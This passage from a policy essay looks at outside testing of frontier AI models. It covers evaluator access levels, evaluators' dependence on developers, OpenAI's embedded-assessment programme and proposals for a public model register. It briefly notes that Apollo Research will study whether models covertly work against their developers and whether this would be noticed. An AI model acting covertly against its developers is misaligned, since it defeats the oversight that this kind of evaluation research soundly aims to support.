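| AL2 | Grey-box: see some of the model's internal workings | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see all of them and fine-tune the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

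Deeper access makes a test more accurate. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 30% of the time. A black-box tester who asks once will probably see a wrong answer and may conclude that the model can't answer it. A grey-box tester can see the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer, and will notice that the model is close to answering correctly. A white-box tester can fine-tune the model to find out how easily it learns to give the right answer.

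METR's access to GPT-5.6 Sol was black-box by this definition, though generous for that level. METR could use the final model and a "railfree" version through OpenAI's interface, and could read the model's raw reasoning and OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. An open-weight model doesn't fit the levels neatly. Anyone can examine and fine-tune it, but they may know almost nothing about its training data or the developer's own test results.

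Time is often the tighter limit on testing. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators' access before release has ranged from none to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, less time than METR usually needs to measure a single time horizon.

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An evaluator with detailed access could leak trade secrets or work out a model's size and design, and a dishonest one could plan an attack using a version that doesn't refuse harmful requests. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies could manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure reading rooms. Their argument is persuasive when access is limited to a few trusted evaluators, especially if a wrong "below threshold" result could do serious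 harm.

### Evaluators who depend on the developer

Some evaluators take money from the developers whose models they test. An evaluator that relies on those fees has a reason to avoid findings that could lose it the next contract.

Even an evaluator that takes no money depends on the company for access. METR tested Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says both sides understood the review as a check for confidential material, and that METR changed none of its conclusions because of it. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore tells readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

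That is unusually candid, and it makes METR's report more trustworthy. It also shows why "tested by an outside organisation" is too vague, since a reader needs to know who paid, who chose the questions, and who could delete or delay the findings.

### What became of the embedded-evaluator pledges

In September 2026, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this with "employee-like access". METR was already working inside Anthropic.

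OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organisations.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice; six people for four months | OpenAI can withhold information and chooses which staff the team can freely speak to |
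| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR proposed in October |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work; six weeks from early December | It can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience, though Goodfire will publish findings |

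The details of METR's and Goodfire's tasks come from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The details of Apollo Research's tasks come from its own *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and from press accounts.

The programme falls short of Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

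Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent company has sued OpenAI, but the published terms support much of the criticism. OpenAI must approve every member of Transluce's team and can refuse Transluce's requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce and Apollo to redact confidential information. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

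Some of the other terms are better than evaluators have usually had. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs, and it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It will also give its unredacted findings to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can say how redactions affected its conclusions, and OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but insists that it doesn't meet the pledge. Both points are fair. The right to publish refusals is especially valuable, because a company that refuses a reasonable request will have to defend the refusal in public.

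The length of the visits also matters. Two METR staff and another researcher had six days on site in total to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Visits of six weeks or four months should let people read more of the evidence themselves.

Even if the assessments go well, they will leave most capability ratings unchecked, because they focus on whether OpenAI's models behave as intended and whether its safeguards work. None of the four assessors has announced plans to check, for example, whether OpenAI was right to rate GPT-6 Astra below Critical for biological weapons.

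## Should there be one public register?

No government appears to publish a list of advanced models that shows which have been tested for dangerous capabilities. To check one model, a reader may have to search its developer's system cards, several evaluators' websites and the press. Since 2023 some academics have argued that developers should have to enter their models in a government register. A public register would be worth having, but most of these proposals are for one that only officials could read in full.

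### What the proposals would put on file

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has been involved in much of this work. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for national registers four months after GPT-4 came out. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which she co-wrote, set out a detailed design, and *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) restated the case for registers.

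American politicians and one developer have proposed laws that would collect some of the same information. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 Senate bill, and Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a House bill from June 2026. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act followed in July. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Anthropic was privately promoting its own draft in October.

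| Proposal | Who files, and when | What they file | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and colleagues, 2023 | Developers of models slightly beyond GPT-4, before deployment | Size, training methods and data, known capabilities | Possibly some details that aren't trade secrets |
| McKernon and colleagues, 2024 | Developers, before public release, with a check twice a year | The same, plus security, monitoring and the results of any tests | Whether a model is registered |
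| Hadfield, 2026 | Developers of frontier models, before deployment | Size, training data, tests done, known risks | Buyers can check registration |
| Senate bill, 2025 | Developers of models over 10^26 operations, before deployment | Code, weights and training data on request, for government tests | Unclear; some tests could be classified |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, 2026 | Developers of models the Commerce Department designates, within seven days of a discovery | Dangerous capabilities and incidents | Unclear; the bill protects sensitive information |
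| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Developers of frontier models | Incident reports and plans for severe risks | Information about the models |
| Anthropic's draft, 2026 | Outside evaluators, within 72 hours of finishing an assessment | Any imminent severe risk they find | Developers' findings, in some form |

Press accounts of the four legislative proposals don't mention a public list of models with the test status of each. Anthropic's draft includes a register, but for evaluators rather than models. None of the four appears to have become law. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) said on 1 December that the shape of any AI legislation was still unclear.

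Under the academic proposals, a developer could register a model without testing it. McKernon and colleagues considered evaluation too immature to make any particular test compulsory, so developers would only report the tests they had chosen to run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and suggests that regulators could eventually use independent tests to decide whether to allow a release. Even an entry of "none" under testing would be useful, because outsiders can't currently distinguish an untested model from one whose results stayed private.

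The 2024 design also shows how hard it is to decide which models to list. McKernon and colleagues suggested registering any model trained with at least 10^26 operations or 10^14 tokens, or with at least a trillion active parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is close to the EU's compute threshold, falls below all three. A fourth rule covers models over 10^23 operations that have been shown to make dangerous work such as cyberattacks easier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro could qualify under that rule, but someone would have to test it first. McKernon and colleagues gave the figures only as examples, chose them to exclude the models of the time, and expected them to change.

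To reduce paperwork, one proposal would let a developer register a family of models. A new version would need a full entry only if its size, compute, training data or performance on a dangerous capability exceeded the family's previous maximum by a set margin, such as 20%. Otherwise the developer would add just its name. If the developer hadn't repeated its hacking tests, an update that used 10% more compute but was much better at hacking could therefore be listed by name alone.

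### What unofficial trackers do instead

The Midas Project's Watchtower dashboard records changes to companies' safety policies and apparent breaches of them. In one case Gallagher describes, xAI's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on MASK, an honesty test. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. The company said the limit didn't apply to a coding model. It later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, whose rate Gallagher gives as 49%.

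Finding that breach required reading both the promise and the score, so a register that recorded only "tested" would not have revealed it. But Watchtower tracks developers' promises, so it has little to check when a developer has made none. It also depends on a small nonprofit continuing to read the documents and question the companies.

Other trackers have different gaps. The Midas Project (2025) checked whether sixteen companies had kept the promises they made in Seoul, but only against a single deadline. It found that most had fallen short, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. METR compares the wording of twelve companies' policies and occasionally updates the comparison. The Future of Life Institute grades each company. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first in July with a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.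 A buyer can't tell from a company's grade whether anyone has tested the model the company is selling.

Epoch's list of large models, Concordia's and Gray Swan's benchmark results, and the Evaluation Cards database each contain part of what a register would hold. None of them seems to combine a full list of releases with each developer's determinations, and their publishers cannot make a company supply a missing result.

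### What a register would add

Hadfield argues for registration because "you can't regulate what you can't see". A full register would show the total number of models, which outsiders can now only estimate. Anyone could then work out what share of models had been tested in each risk area and which ones had not. SemiAnalysis had to compile its own list of Chinese releases to do this, and that list stops in mid-September.

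Even a register's empty entries would be useful. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, outsiders had to notice that the card was missing and ask about it. In a register, customers and journalists could see the empty entry, and evaluators could use such entries to choose what to test next.

A single register would make developers only somewhat easier to compare. It could show the same fields for every company, but OpenAI's High threshold and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold still wouldn't be equivalent, so the register would have to display the wording of each threshold beside the result.

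These benefits depend on publication, which the academic proposals mostly leave out. Officials with a confidential register could see the gaps, but customers and independent researchers couldn't. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers already share many details with government institutes and that testing before release is sometimes rushed. More reviewers would have a better chance of catching mistakes.

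### What happened when medicine tried it

Medicine has already tried to prevent missing results by making registration compulsory. Researchers used to leave many disappointing trials unpublished, which made treatments look better than they were. In 2005 leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that hadn't been registered at the start. A 2007 US law then required the sponsors of many drug and device trials to register them on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov and to post the results there, usually within a year of completion.

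Many sponsors didn't comply. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre reported in The Lancet on 4,209 trials whose results were legally due. Sponsors had posted results on time for 41% of them and at all for 64%, leaving about 1,500 trials with no posted results. The researchers thought weak enforcement was the likely cause. Registration hadn't solved the problem, but the researchers could not have counted the missing results without it.

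Registration may have done more to stop researchers from choosing their measure of success after seeing the data. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large US government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome in advance. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials found a significant benefit, compared with two of the 25 later ones. Other changes in medicine over those years could explain part of the drop.

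The comparison exposes a weakness in the academic proposals for AI. Medical researchers register a trial before they know the result, whereas an AI developer would register a model after testing it and could leave out tests it didn't like. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of getting a reassuringly low score on any one biology test. If the developer runs five independent tests, the chance of at least one reassuring score is:

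1 − 0.7^5 ≈ 83%

If a developer ran five tests on a dangerous model and filed only the one result that showed no danger, the register would make the model look safe. If the developer had to register all five tests beforehand, readers would see that four results were missing.

Two papers propose registration of this kind. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that government AI institutes host a secure register for studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, and that independent experts review the methods before anyone collects data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls for developers, before they decide on deployment, to register the harms they will test for, how they will sample and what result would change their decision.

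An AI test is easier to hide than a clinical trial. A trial needs patients, doctors and usually an ethics committee, while a few employees can run a benchmark in an afternoon. Requiring developers to register every informal run would be unreasonable. They could reasonably register only the tests on which they intend to base a determination about dangerous capabilities, and a regulator could then refuse determinations based on unregistered tests.

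### Secrets and dangerous details

A register would hold information that rivals want, such as a model's size, design and training data. McKernon and colleagues would keep nearly all of it confidential. They cite the US drug regulator, which publishes basic facts and approval status but protects proprietary details. An AI register could likewise publish only the fields in the imaginary Apex 2.7 entry from the first section and keep training details, test questions and methods confidential. Developers already publish most of those public fields in their better system cards.

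The objection that a public register would help criminals choose a model is harder to answer. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, warns in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* that reports on biology tests may draw attention to ways of misusing AI. It proposes three tiers of disclosure, so that the public sees less than more trusted readers do.

Publishing a closed model's test results adds little danger. An attacker who reads that GPT-6 Astra was rated Critical for cyberattack still has to get past its safeguards. An entry showing that an open-weight model had reached a biological threshold would be more useful to an attacker, because anyone could download that model and remove its refusals.

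The register could withhold an alarming outcome and show only that the test exists. But if officials withheld only alarming outcomes, readers could infer that every model with a withheld outcome was dangerous. Officials would have to withhold biology outcomes for all open-weight models, including harmless ones. This would lose some of the public benefit but is probably worthwhile. The case for withholding hacking results is weaker, because defenders need to know what attackers can download, and attackers can test the models themselves.

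### False confidence and official power

A completed entry can make a poorly tested model look safe. McKernon and colleagues propose issuing a logo that developers could show to customers, which would make this problem worse. They compare the logo to the padlock in a web browser, but a fraudulent website can have a padlock too. Registration under their scheme would mean only that the developer had filed its paperwork, so there should be no logo.

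Precise wording would help with the rest. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* recommends reporting the claim that a test supports, not just what the testers saw. If a model failed at an attack in all ten attempts, "success rate probably below 26%" (at 95% confidence, since 0.74^10 ≈ 0.05) is a better entry than "cannot do it".

Developers would still write most of the entries, and they have reasons to write flattering ones. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A public register could increase that pressure, so somebody independent needs to check the entries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep access to companies' private information,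 but its proposal doesn't cover open-weight models.

Hadfield would also let the government suspend a model's registration, which would force its commercial buyers to stop using it. This power could contain a newly discovered danger quickly, but officials could also misuse it. In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from public use for nearly three weeks. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that members of Congress from both parties questioned the legal basis. Anthropic's draft bill would leave suspensions to a federal judge. A public list would work without the power to suspend registrations, and would be easier to pass without it.

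### Small, foreign and anonymous developers

The paperwork would be harder on small companies than on large ones, but the family rule and a high threshold for inclusion would spare most of them. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should cover large developers instead of particular models. That is a sensible way to decide who must file, but a register of companies, like New York's, can't show which releases haven't been tested.

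Foreign developers could ignore another country's register, so Hadfield would also penalize commercial buyers who didn't check that a model was registered. A foreign company would then have to register to keep those customers. Software might repeat the check each time a customer's program called the model. This would work well for models sold as an online service.

A public register could not stop someone from posting a model's weights anonymously, and it would do little about them afterwards. A downloaded copy runs without contacting the developer, and McKernon and colleagues concede that prosecuting individual users would be a poor use of public money. But the register's keepers could open an entry for any widely used model without waiting for its developer to file, and fill it with outside results, such as CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro. For an anonymous model, the entry might read only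 "developer unknown, no published evaluation found", which a hospital or a small business would want to know before installing the model.
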